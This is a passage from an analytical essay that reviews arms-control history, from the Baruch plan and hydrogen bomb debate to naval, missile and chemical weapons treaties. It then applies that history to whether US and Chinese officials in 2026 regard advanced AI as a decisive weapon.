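The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits and laboratories and stop its own bomb program while the United States still had bombs. If the arrangement had then collapsed, the United States would have kept its weapons and the knowledge to make more. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

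Truman was willing in principle to give up the bomb, but he wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb, and the Soviet government never offered to halt it while the Americans kept theirs. At the end of 1946, the United Nations commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because it could not work without Soviet consent.

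Distrust over inspection explains much of this just as well as the bomb's value does. Soviet delegates objected that the authority would answer to a majority friendly to Washington and would interfere in the Soviet economy. Both complaints were still being made in 1949, as the record of the United Nations' *Two Hundred and Fifty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1949) shows. The Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky had spoken of an "obedient majority", and a speaker in the same debate said that American maps were accurate, apparently unlike Soviet ones.

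Accurate maps would have helped American bombers find their targets, so secrecy helped protect the weaker side, and inspectors would have taken some of that secrecy away. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* quotes the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on how the openness that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses for the other side to attack.

Historians have far fuller American records than Soviet ones for 1946, so they can't say how much of the Soviet refusal came from wanting the bomb and how much from fear of inspectors. The American offer also doesn't prove that Washington would have kept its side of the bargain, because a state risks little by making an offer that the other side is almost certain to refuse.

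### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

American monitoring aircraft detected fallout from the first Soviet atomic test in September 1949, years before most officials had expected one. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made American bombs, then asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a "super", or hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, and the super would use one to ignite the fusion of deuterium, a form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap and designers could keep adding more, so the only limit on the explosion was how large a bomb a plane or ship could carry.

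The General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. It put the chance of producing the weapon within five years at better than even, but none of the eight members present supported an all-out effort. Six thought the United States should commit itself never to build a super, because it would mostly kill civilians and its dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage". One of the six was Lee DuBridge, who twenty years later questioned the case for biological weapons in front of Nixon. The other two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon an evil thing, but wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it.

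The committee also thought the hydrogen bomb, or "super," was redundant. Six members wrote that if the Soviet Union attacked with supers, retaliating with the existing American stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective" to using a super.

The physics gave this some support. The area a blast destroys grows more slowly than its energy, at roughly the two-thirds power, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful destroys only about 100 times the area. The commission's memorandum to Truman, which Lilienthal sent in November (*Development of a “Super” Bomb*, 1949), added that by 1956 a super program might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy, compared with making more atomic bombs. One reason was that a reactor making tritium, the hydrogen isotope needed to start the fusion, could be making plutonium for atomic bombs instead.

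In the same report, the committee urged the commission to study how to produce more bomb material and to work harder on battlefield atomic weapons, so it was not against nuclear weapons in general. It advised the president to renounce a weapon it considered redundant, as most of Nixon's advisers later did with biological weapons.

### The case for building it

Lilienthal, now the commission's chairman, and two of his colleagues opposed the super. The other two members, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls. If that failed, they wanted to build the bomb, provided the Defense Department agreed.

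Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, made the boldest case for the super. In *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, he accused its opponents of contradicting themselves. If the super did no more than atomic bombs, he argued, there was no reason to single it out. If it was a wholly new order of destruction, "its military role would seem to be decisive". He calculated that matching one super that destroyed 1,000 square miles would take about 143 atomic bombs.

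This dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a bigger bomb can kill many more people without changing who wins if smaller bombs can already destroy the targets that matter. McMahon conceded that only two or three Soviet cities were said to be large enough to need a hydrogen bomb, but replied that it could also destroy fleets, armies, oil fields and scattered air bases, and could miss by ten miles and still destroy its target.

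McMahon's better argument was about speed. An attacker could drop half a dozen supers on the enemy's main industrial areas and save hundreds of atomic bombs for the enemy's air and naval bases. The victim might then be unable to retaliate, and the American atomic stockpile would not be a substitute for supers because much of it might never reach the Soviet Union. McMahon thought that only supers might make an American victory possible, so he clearly considered them decisive, though he admitted that he was not a professional strategist.

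The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) began by warning that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb. They said the United States had to find out whether the bomb was possible. If it was, they thought it might deter war and would add flexibility to their plans, but they did not say it would win a war.

Dean thought the super (the hydrogen bomb) "might be a decisive weapon" in reprisal, but he also thought it a mistake to renounce something about which so little was known. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, opposed the United States unilaterally giving up "any weapon" that an enemy could reasonably be expected to have. This was his main argument, and it would have applied to almost any weapon the Soviet Union might build. He also thought the super might be critically useful against a large army, but left the final judgement of its military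 value to the Defense Department.

### Truman's decision and the test ban of 1952

On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work would continue on all atomic weapons, "including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb" (quoted in Shutt 1991, *Fission or Fusion?*). Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who worked on the review, later recalled that Truman made the decision in a short meeting. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when his advisers said they could, he replied that the United States had no choice.

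Formally, Truman had approved only an effort to find out whether the hydrogen bomb would work. His advisers, quoted in the terms of reference in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, questioned whether a program to determine feasibility would prejudge the more fundamental decisions that would follow a successful test. In March 1950, about a year before physicists found a workable design, Truman ordered preparations for production.

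In 1952 a State Department panel led by Oppenheimer considered postponing the first hydrogen bomb test and proposing that the United States and the Soviet Union agree never to hold one. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, pressed the idea hardest. The scientists believed that only a full explosion could prove a design, so a ban on tests would in practice ban the weapon. It would also need no inspectors, since each country could detect the other's explosions from a distance. Fermi and Rabi had made the same point about detection in 1949.

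McMahon had already given the main objection to relying on detection. He saw little advantage in learning that Russia nearly had the super if the United States was by then too far behind to catch up. The invented transmitter in the first section raised the same problem. Fermi and Rabi's answer was that atomic bombs would protect the country in the meantime. The case for the test ban therefore depended on the earlier claim that the super was redundant, which the government had rejected. In 1952 the acting Secretary of Defense, William Foster, warned in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that it would be disastrous if the Russians got such weapons first.

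Senior officials rejected the proposal that October, and Washington never put it to Moscow. On 1 November the United States exploded a device about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a much smaller thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a full-scale one in November 1955.

The physicist Herbert York, who had run one of the American weapons laboratories, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. He argued that the United States could have relied on its atomic bombs while it caught up with any Soviet hydrogen bomb. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design his country's hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken an American halt for a trick or a sign of weakness. They could both be right, since York was judging the risk to the United States and Sakharov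 was judging how the Soviet Union would have responded.

### Uncertainty, fear and inspection

Crozier, Mahan and Dean argued that a government should not renounce a weapon before it knew what the weapon could do. Kissinger made a similar argument about toxins and Nixon overruled him, but much less was at stake in that case.

Uncertainty about a weapon's value can also make it easier to ban. Paul Scharre, in a passage reprinted by AI Safety Fundamentals, points out that armed forces do not yet have new weapons in their inventories, and that governments may not want to risk an arms race over weapons of uncertain value. The balloon ban of 1899 fits his account, since no army had a balloon that was useful for bombing. In 1949 the same uncertainty made a ban harder, when the possible gain was much larger and the Soviet Union had just shown that it could build an atomic bomb.

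The American papers of 1949 show more fear of a Soviet hydrogen bomb than evidence that an American one would be useful. A working agreement between the two countries would have removed much of that fear. McMahon was willing to trade the bomb for an enforceable system of control, and Strauss objected to renouncing it before disarmament was universal. Both refused to give it up alone or in return for a promise, but neither wanted to keep it regardless of what the Soviet Union did. How far they would have gone if the Soviet Union had accepted real controls is unknown, because both expected it to refuse.

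The claim that powers never give up weapons they judge decisive therefore needs a qualification. In these cases, powers refused to give up a possibly decisive weapon first, or on trust. None of them turned down a mutual ban that it believed would hold, because nobody managed to offer one. The 1952 proposal came closest to such an offer, and the American government's unwillingness even to explore it is the best evidence here that inspection was not the only obstacle.

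Inspection and military value are also hard to separate as explanations. The United States could accept a biological weapons treaty without inspectors because it expected that a country that cheated would gain little. But McMahon feared that a single undetected hydrogen bomb program could lead to the country's destruction, so he rejected what he called a "mere paper pledge".

Soviet secrecy was a separate obstacle, because Stalin's government would have resisted foreign inspectors whatever weapon they were looking for. It might have objected less if inspectors could have checked its atomic plants without seeing the rest of the country, but nobody had a way to do that in 1946.

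## Cases that do not fit, and other explanations

The great powers would not give up the atomic or hydrogen bomb before their rivals did, or on trust. But governments have sometimes limited or even destroyed weapons they valued highly. Five naval powers agreed in 1922 to limit their battleships, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their nuclear missiles. South Africa took apart six finished atomic bombs. If any of these governments renounced a weapon it still thought decisive, step 1 of the argument is false.

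### Battleships and submarines in 1922

In November 1921 the United States brought the main naval powers together in Washington. Charles Evans Hughes, the Secretary of State, proposed that they scrap many of their capital ships (battleships and the faster battlecruisers) and build no more for ten years. In his speech, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), he cited American naval experts' advice that capital ship tonnage was a fair measure of a navy's strength. A few years later, a U.S. Navy board quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences* still treated the battleship as the backbone of the fleet. Battle fleets were therefore about as close to decisive as any weapon of the time.

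New Zealand's delegate, Sir John Salmond (1922), reported in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* that the United States agreed to dispose of thirty capital ships totalling 845,740 tons, more than it kept. Fifteen of these ships were still under construction, and the government had already spent $332 million on them. Britain gave up twenty ships and Japan eighteen. In the long run, Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

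No country gave up battleships altogether, so this was a cap. The delegates based the ratio roughly on the strength of existing fleets, and a battle fleet is useful mainly against other battle fleets. If all the fleets shrink in proportion, no navy loses much. Salmond thought the main purpose was to save money, since Britain alone had been preparing to build four ships at about £10 million each. He also thought that ending the race would remove the temptation to attack a rival before it grew too strong.

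Japan had to accept three-fifths of the British and American tonnage. In return, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Britain and the United States promised not to turn their Pacific islands into naval bases from which to challenge Japan. The promise did not cover Hawaii, but it made the larger fleets harder to use near Japan.

The powers also left themselves other ways to fight at sea. They limited the tonnage of aircraft carriers but not the number of cruisers, submarines or aircraft. Salmond criticised them for restricting the battleship while leaving aircraft, the most dangerous future threat to it, unrestricted. A member at war could suspend its obligations, and any member could end the treaty from the end of 1936 with two years' notice. Japan later demanded equality in every type of ship, and Hall (1982), a history of the naval treaties,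 dates the end of naval limitation to 1936.

At the same conference, Britain proposed abolishing submarines. Its delegates argued that submarines inevitably led to attacks on civilians, but Britain also had a military reason. During the First World War, the nine or ten German submarines usually near its coasts had kept at least three thousand British vessels occupied. France, Italy and Japan opposed abolition. The American delegation's advisory committee, which the U.S. Naval Institute article also quotes, called the submarine "particularly an instrument of weak naval powers", because a navy that dominates the surface would rather rely on its surface fleet.

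Even a cap on submarines failed. The United States first suggested 90,000 tons each for itself and Britain, which was far more than any navy had in service. It then suggested 60,000, but France and Japan refused. Britain replied that it could not limit the cruisers and destroyers it needed to hunt submarines.

Governments found battleships easier to limit than submarines, even though most admirals thought battleships more important. A proportional cap on battleships left each navy about as strong as before relative to the others. Abolishing submarines would have left France with no good way to threaten a stronger surface fleet, while Britain would not have needed a substitute.

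American policy on submarines changed with the likely enemy. According to Lawrence Douglas, writing for the Naval Submarine League, the United States defended the submarine in 1921 but supported abolishing it in 1930, by which time Japan had replaced Britain as the main threat. Britain, the United States and Japan instead agreed that year to cap their submarine fleets at 52,700 tons each. American officials did not foresee how much their submarines would contribute to victory over Japan.

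### Nuclear missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union both thought nuclear weapons decisive, but they first limited their long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, and later treaties reduced the number of warheads. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that it had 12,187 in January 2026.

The two countries could cut so many warheads because an arsenal can be decisive even if most of its warheads add little. Suppose a government thinks 100 warheads are enough to retaliate, and expects a surprise attack to destroy nine in ten of its own. It then needs 1,000. Another 9,000 add little unless its rival builds more accurate missiles or better defenses, and a treaty can limit those too. In 1972 the two countries also agreed to restrict missile defenses, which helped both keep a second-strike capability, meaning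 forces that can survive an attack and retaliate.

In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Those missiles were largely redundant, because each country could reach the same targets with longer-range missiles or with missiles on submarines and aircraft. The treaty lasted until 2019.

Their leaders had come closer to giving up all nuclear weapons in October 1986, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik and discussed eliminating them. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine American work on missile defense to the laboratory and Reagan refused. Reagan hoped that missile defenses would protect the country instead, so he was not proposing to give up the weapons without a replacement. Neither government had worked out such a treaty, and either might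 have backed away from it. Still, two leaders with authority over the weapons seriously discussed giving them up, which is a reason not to treat step 1 as a law.

A cap is harder to agree on when the parties are unequal. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026, and President Trump wants a new one that includes China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. A treaty based on existing numbers would keep China in third place, much as the naval treaty did with Japan. The three presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin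 release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### States that gave up the bomb

In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had secretly built six atomic bombs and then destroyed them. South Africa is still the only state to have dismantled nuclear weapons that it developed itself, according to the FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* (2023).

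De Klerk (1993), in *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, explained why South Africa had built nuclear bombs. In 1974 the government feared Soviet expansion in southern Africa, and from 1975 Cuban troops gathered in Angola. South Africa was isolated and could not count on outside help if attacked. If its position became desperate, the government planned to tell the United States or another major power about the bombs in confidence, hoping to persuade it to intervene. De Klerk said the government never intended to use them.

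By the end of 1989 the Cold War was ending and Cuba had agreed to withdraw 50,000 troops from Angola. De Klerk said the bombs had become "superfluous" and an obstacle to better foreign relations. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, promising, like most states, not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the United States lifted its nuclear sanctions.

This speech is weaker evidence than the American papers of 1969, because de Klerk gave it three years after the decision and wanted to reassure foreign governments. Outsiders have often suspected that the white minority government also did not want to leave the bombs to a government elected by the majority, a motive he did not mention. But the strategy he described was to use the bombs to bring a stronger country into a war, and they would have settled the war only if that country had then fought it.

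Sweden is a harder case. It began studying an atomic bomb in 1945 and could probably have built one by the 1960s. Its military commanders wanted small nuclear weapons to use against an invasion, and might fairly have called them decisive for Sweden's defense. The government kept postponing the decision, and in 1968 it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The bombs would have taken money from the air force and other conventional forces, and many Swedes opposed them. Although Sweden was officially neutral, many of its planners expected the United States to help if the Soviet Union attacked. Historians disagree about how much each reason mattered.

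South Korea and Taiwan had secret nuclear weapons programs and dropped them under pressure from the United States, on which they relied for protection. In the 1990s Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up Soviet warheads left on their territory, but Moscow controlled the launch codes.

So far, a major power has meant any state able to build the weapon itself. That definition is too broad, because it puts Sweden and South Korea in the same group as the United States. A state that can rely on a stronger country's weapons has a substitute for its own, which the strongest countries lack.

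### The ban on chemical weapons

Nixon kept chemical weapons in 1969 because his advisers thought they were useful. Yet the United States and Russia both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and requires its members to destroy their chemical weapons and accept inspections.

In 1969 Nixon's advisers wanted chemical weapons mainly to answer a Soviet gas attack in Europe, and nobody claimed that gas would win a war. By 1991 the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe was dissolving. That May, President George H. W. Bush promised that the United States would give up chemical weapons, even for retaliation, once the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect.

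Some countries without nuclear weapons had more reason to keep gas. Price and Tannenwald write that many Arab governments opposed the convention because Israel had an undeclared nuclear arsenal, and they wanted all weapons of mass destruction eliminated together. The Arab governments' position fits Devereaux's suspicion that powerful states ban what they no longer need.

### The cases compared

| Case | Did governments think it decisive? | Outcome | What they kept or gained instead |
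|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing from balloons, 1899–1907 | Possibly, in later battles | Five-year ban; leading air powers refused to renew it | Airships and, later, aircraft |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Nobody knew | Most powers accepted a ban; the United States refused | Ordinary shells |
| Atomic bomb, 1946 | Yes | No agreement | Nothing |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–52 | Officials disagreed | Built | Nothing; opponents thought atomic bombs enough |
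| Biological weapons, 1969 | No | Renounced | Nuclear and chemical weapons |
| Toxins, 1970 | No | Renounced | Other chemical weapons |
| Battleships, 1922 | Yes | Capped until 1936 | A fixed ratio and limits on Pacific bases |
| Submarines, 1922 | Perhaps, for weaker navies | No ban or cap | Nothing |
| Long-range nuclear missiles, from 1972 | Yes | Capped and reduced | Rough parity and a second-strike capability |
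| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | No | Renounced until 2019 | Other nuclear missiles |
| South African bombs, about 1990 | Probably not | Renounced | A safer region and better foreign relations |
| Swedish program, 1960s | Some commanders did | Stopped | Conventional forces and hope of American help |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | No | Renounced | Conventional and, for some, nuclear weapons |

No great power in the table renounced a weapon that its government thought decisive. But several of these judgements are uncertain, and the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the nuclear missile all come from the same rivalry.

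### Military value against horribleness

Scharre and Lamberth explain the record with two conditions. Governments must want a limit, and it must be feasible. How much they want one depends on the weapon's military value weighed against its perceived "horribleness", which includes needless suffering, harm to civilians, and danger to political or military stability. A limit is more feasible if the rule is clear, states can obey it and check that others do, and only a few states have to agree.

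Their best evidence that feasibility matters comes from the Second World War. Britain and Germany feared gas attacks and the bombing of cities, and at first avoided both. Neither government thought that bombing cities would bring a quick victory. In August 1940 some German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Germany began the Blitz, and soon both were trying to terrorise civilians, but neither used gas against the other.

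Scharre and Lamberth think the difference lay in the rules. "No gas" is a simple rule, and a commander can keep gas locked away. It was much harder to bomb factories without hitting the houses nearby, and each country took the other's mistakes for deliberate attacks. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* cites the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states and found that violations of the rules by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

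Someone who thinks military value decides the matter can reply that both countries kept their gas throughout the war, so they refrained from using it but did not renounce it. The permanent ban on blinding lasers is a better example of renunciation, but armies are still allowed to use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, so the blinding kind was redundant.

The two views also agree about decisive weapons, since Scharre and Lamberth think governments keep nuclear weapons for their military value despite finding them far more horrible than gas. Crootof, on whose work they draw, argues that a weapon is hard to ban if it is the only way to achieve some goal. In Scharre and Lamberth's examples, horribleness leads to a ban mainly when the weapon is not especially valuable.

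Their theory is also hard to test, because nobody can measure value and horribleness in the same units. If a government keeps a weapon, an observer can always say that the weapon's value to the government outweighed its horribleness, and the same circular reasoning threatens step 1. Feasibility is easier to judge in advance, and it explains why restraint over gas outlasted restraint over bombing, which step 1 cannot explain.

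### Taboos

Price and Tannenwald think a taboo can make a weapon seem less useful and change which consequences leaders will accept. Fear of retaliation cannot explain every case in which armies chose not to use gas. The United States did not use it in Korea or Vietnam, and France did not use it in Algeria, though their opponents could not have retaliated with gas. American forces also did not use gas against Japanese troops dug into caves on Pacific islands, where Price and Tannenwald think it would have been very effective.

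They also show that chance helped create the taboo. Delegates at The Hague accepted the ban on gas shells in 1899 largely because they thought it unimportant. Negotiators in 1922 and 1925 then found it easier to ban gas because they believed they were only repeating an existing rule. Governments' excuses changed over time. Germany defended its use of gas in the First World War by arguing that gas was no crueller than blowing men apart with artillery. Iraq used gas in the 1980s but denied it until the last year of its war with Iran, when it claimed a right to defend itself while saying it supported the general rule.

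Scharre and Lamberth treat horribleness as a matter of how governments perceive a weapon. Price goes further. He does not think death by gas is necessarily worse than death by other weapons (*Taboo or Not Taboo*, Duck of Minerva, 2013), though he still thinks the taboo is worth keeping.

Tannenwald makes a similar case about nuclear weapons in *The Nuclear Taboo*. She examines four occasions when American leaders considered using them: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. She argues that a growing taboo, as well as deterrence, held American leaders back after 1945.

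The nuclear taboo is the strongest candidate for a norm against a decisive weapon, but it has restrained the use of nuclear weapons without ending their possession. Nine states have them, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that the number in military stockpiles grew by about 130 during 2025. Taboos can also weaken when the stakes rise. In 1945 General George Marshall, the head of the US Army, proposed using gas against the Japanese, despite the taboo and the American policy of not using it first. Price and Tannenwald themselves list other reasons why American leaders did not use nuclear weapons in the early years, including a shortage of bombs and doubts about how well they would work.

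This reply leaves open where judgements of usefulness come from. If generals think they can do without gas because their army has avoided it for decades, the taboo is the deeper cause of the renunciation, though step 1 would still have predicted it. Such a change is slow, and governments took 94 years to go from banning gas shells to banning chemical weapons entirely.

### Missing cases

A list of treaties is a biased sample of attempts at arms control. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) analyses 128 agreements signed between 1817 and 2021. Such a collection cannot include the ban on hydrogen bomb tests that American officials considered in 1952 but never proposed to Moscow. It also leaves out any weapon that officials thought too valuable to discuss.

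States therefore probably refuse to limit decisive weapons more often than the written record shows, which would favor step 1. But the missing cases could also count against it. Governments sometimes abandon weapons without signing anything, and Scharre and Lamberth cite American and Soviet restraint over anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs. If a government quietly cancelled a program that its own staff thought decisive, the papers may still be secret.

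A treaty can also look more successful than it is if the weapon's main users do not join. Wan and colleagues count 111 signatories to the ban on cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia and China did not sign.

Very few cases are informative. In three of them, in 1946, 1949–52 and 1986, great powers considered giving up a weapon that many officials thought decisive, but did not do so. If such talks had an even chance of succeeding each time, three failures in a row would still happen one time in eight. The cases are also not independent, since all three involved the same two countries, which distrusted each other throughout. The record is therefore some reason to expect another refusal, but not proof that one is certain.

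### What survives of step 1

Step 1 held that major powers renounce a weapons program only when they judge the weapon marginal or redundant. The evidence supports a narrower claim:

A great power is unlikely to renounce a weapon it judges decisive, and has never done so before its rivals or on trust. It may accept a cap that leaves it about as strong against its rivals as before. A smaller state may renounce even a weapon it could build and would find very useful, if the danger has passed or it expects a stronger country to protect it.

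This version still leaves open whether a great power would give up a decisive weapon under an agreement it trusted. It also makes South Africa and Sweden less relevant to the United States and China, which have no stronger country to protect them. The naval and missile treaties are more relevant, because great powers agreed to them and the weapons mattered. Both depended on the parties accepting their relative positions, and Japan left the naval system when it would no longer accept three-fifths.

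## Do governments believe advanced AI will be decisive?

Step 2 of the argument is that officials in the major powers believe advanced AI will be decisive. This step does not depend on whether they are right.

The evidence is poorer than for the hydrogen bomb or biological weapons, because governments still keep the equivalent papers on AI secret. Outsiders have to rely on speeches, published strategies and spending. Speeches are the weakest evidence, because an official who talks about AI is often trying to persuade Congress or warn a rival. Strategies and spending are better evidence, because a published strategy gives subordinates instructions and spending on AI leaves less money for other things.

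### American leaders and the calls to slow down

In September 2026, senior Pentagon officials rejected calls from the heads of several AI companies for slower development. Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, told Politico that winning the AI race was probably among the most important things the United States had to do, for both military and economic reasons. He also said the country could not lose this race, according to the Hungarian daily Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026).

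Meink clearly thinks AI is important, but he may not think it decisive. Losing a race can do a country serious harm even if winning would gain it little, as with the hypothetical transmitter in the first section. In 1949, the Joint Chiefs had a similar fear of losing the race for the hydrogen bomb.

The Pentagon's top AI officer answered the same calls by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Strauss had objected to giving up the hydrogen bomb on much the same grounds. The remark doesn't show what the officer would think of a limit that also bound China.

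Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, played down the danger of AI. He told a defense industry conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" of fears about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He thought the free market, cooperation among companies and engagement with the government could reduce the harms, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026).

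President Trump also refused to slow down. He said the fears were unfounded because people would stay in control of advanced AI, and he called the dangers a hoax. In a social media post quoted in *Trump floats 'AI Force' to boost industry* (Graham, 2026), he promised to "cherish" AI and help it grow, while also "looking for BAD". A president who thinks the dangers are invented has no reason to accept a limit, whether he expects AI to win wars or only to make the country richer. Trump's refusal matches the prediction in step 4, but it may not have come from the belief described in step 2.

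The Pentagon had also refused to pause in May 2023, when no model came close to advanced AI. Its chief information officer, John Sherman, answered "No" to a proposed six-month halt, as Demarest (2023) reported in *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*. Sherman may have been thinking of later models, but officials can refuse a pause simply because they don't want to fall behind in any useful technology.

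### The Manhattan Project proposal and the "AI-first" memo

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, made the American proposal that comes closest to step 2. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. It also wanted the government to sign long-term contracts with AI and data centre companies and give the project top priority in defense purchasing. The comparison with the atomic bomb suggests the commissioners thought the technology might be decisive, but the commission has no authority over the armed forces.

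The Pentagon's own strategy is less dramatic. In a memo issued on 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that AI would redefine the character of military affairs over the next decade and called this change a race. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its builders intend.

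Hegseth set up seven projects to lead the effort. In one, elite units and technology companies would test new ways of fighting with AI and against it. In others, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) would help commanders plan campaigns and choose strikes, and analysts would turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Another, GenAI.mil, would give the department's three million civilian and military staff access to commercial AI models. According to Graham, it had more than two million users in one week in September.

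Hegseth counted these projects, including GenAI.mil, among "war-winning efforts", but he used "decisive" only for how quickly the department adopts and updates AI. He did not mention AI that surpasses people or a lead that rivals could never close.

Hegseth's rule for buying AI models was that companies should deliver their latest ones to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. By then, anyone with an account could have been using the same model for weeks. A government that expected a particular model to settle its rivalry with China would want it before the public had it, and would probably try to stop its release. Hegseth seems to have expected the advantage to come from using widely available models faster and better than an enemy does.

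He would still have good reason to oppose a limit on training, because it would cut off the supply of better models. The memo also has a classified annex on special initiatives, which may be more ambitious.

The Department of the Navy has a similar strategy for an "AI-first" fleet, which its acting secretary, Hung Cao, said would allow "faster, better decisions". That would be useful, perhaps very useful, to a navy that already has ships and missiles.

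On Trump's orders, the Pentagon has renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, as Vincent (2026) describes in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. The new name is poor evidence of what officials expect AI to become, because the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any person.

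### What the United States pays for

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The contracts total at most $800 million, about 0.6 percent of the roughly $140 billion the Pentagon spent on research, development and testing that year. It spends more on AI in other programs, such as drones, but these contracts were its main purchase of the most advanced general models.

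Low US government spending on AI is weak evidence that officials doubt it will be decisive, because private companies are already building the technology at their own expense. American private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, and the largest data centre companies spent several times that on AI infrastructure in 2025. In his memo, Hegseth proposes to draw on this private investment. In 1942, by contrast, the government had to pay for the whole atomic bomb project because no company was about to build one.

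Officials reveal more when they have to choose between an AI model and something else they want. In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which had demanded extra safeguards on military use of its models. The Pentagon thought the demand infringed on its authority and declared the company a threat to the supply chain. By September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers. Pentagon leaders evidently thought other companies' models could do most of the same jobs.

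Other officials disagreed. In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software they use for weapons and control systems by 1 September, but within a month it told them to ignore the order for now. Senior officials at the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, argued that finding and fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Anthropic's Mythos model. Officials were also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

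This dispute is useful evidence because it had nothing to do with arms control, so citing it avoids circular reasoning. Officials at an agency that used Mythos judged that it had no good substitute in at least one important job, which meets half of the definition of decisive. None of them is reported to have said that it could settle a war.

The Pentagon has been slower to staff its oversight of AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office that has overseen responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026. The vacancies fit Hegseth's preference for speed, but they don't show that he thinks AI will be decisive, because an official can also neglect oversight of a technology he considers merely useful.

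### China

China's government treats AI as very important in its published strategies. In 2017 it called AI a strategic technology and set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In a 2019 defense white paper, it said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. Its "AI Plus" plan of 2025 is mostly about spreading AI through industry, science and public services. None of these documents commits China to being first to build AI that surpasses people.

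China's known military projects are similar to American ones. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of national strategies prepared for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes Chinese engineers training AI to coordinate swarms of drones and "robot wolves". The state-owned arms company Norinco has shown an autonomous combat vehicle that runs on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and another team has used AI to design the electrical systems of warships. Grantland and colleagues conclude that China is going "full steam ahead", but, citing a Brookings report, they add that outsiders cannot judge with high confidence how mature these weapons are. Their survey is a preliminary student project that relies heavily on press reports, so it is better evidence of what China is working on than of its reasons for doing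 so.

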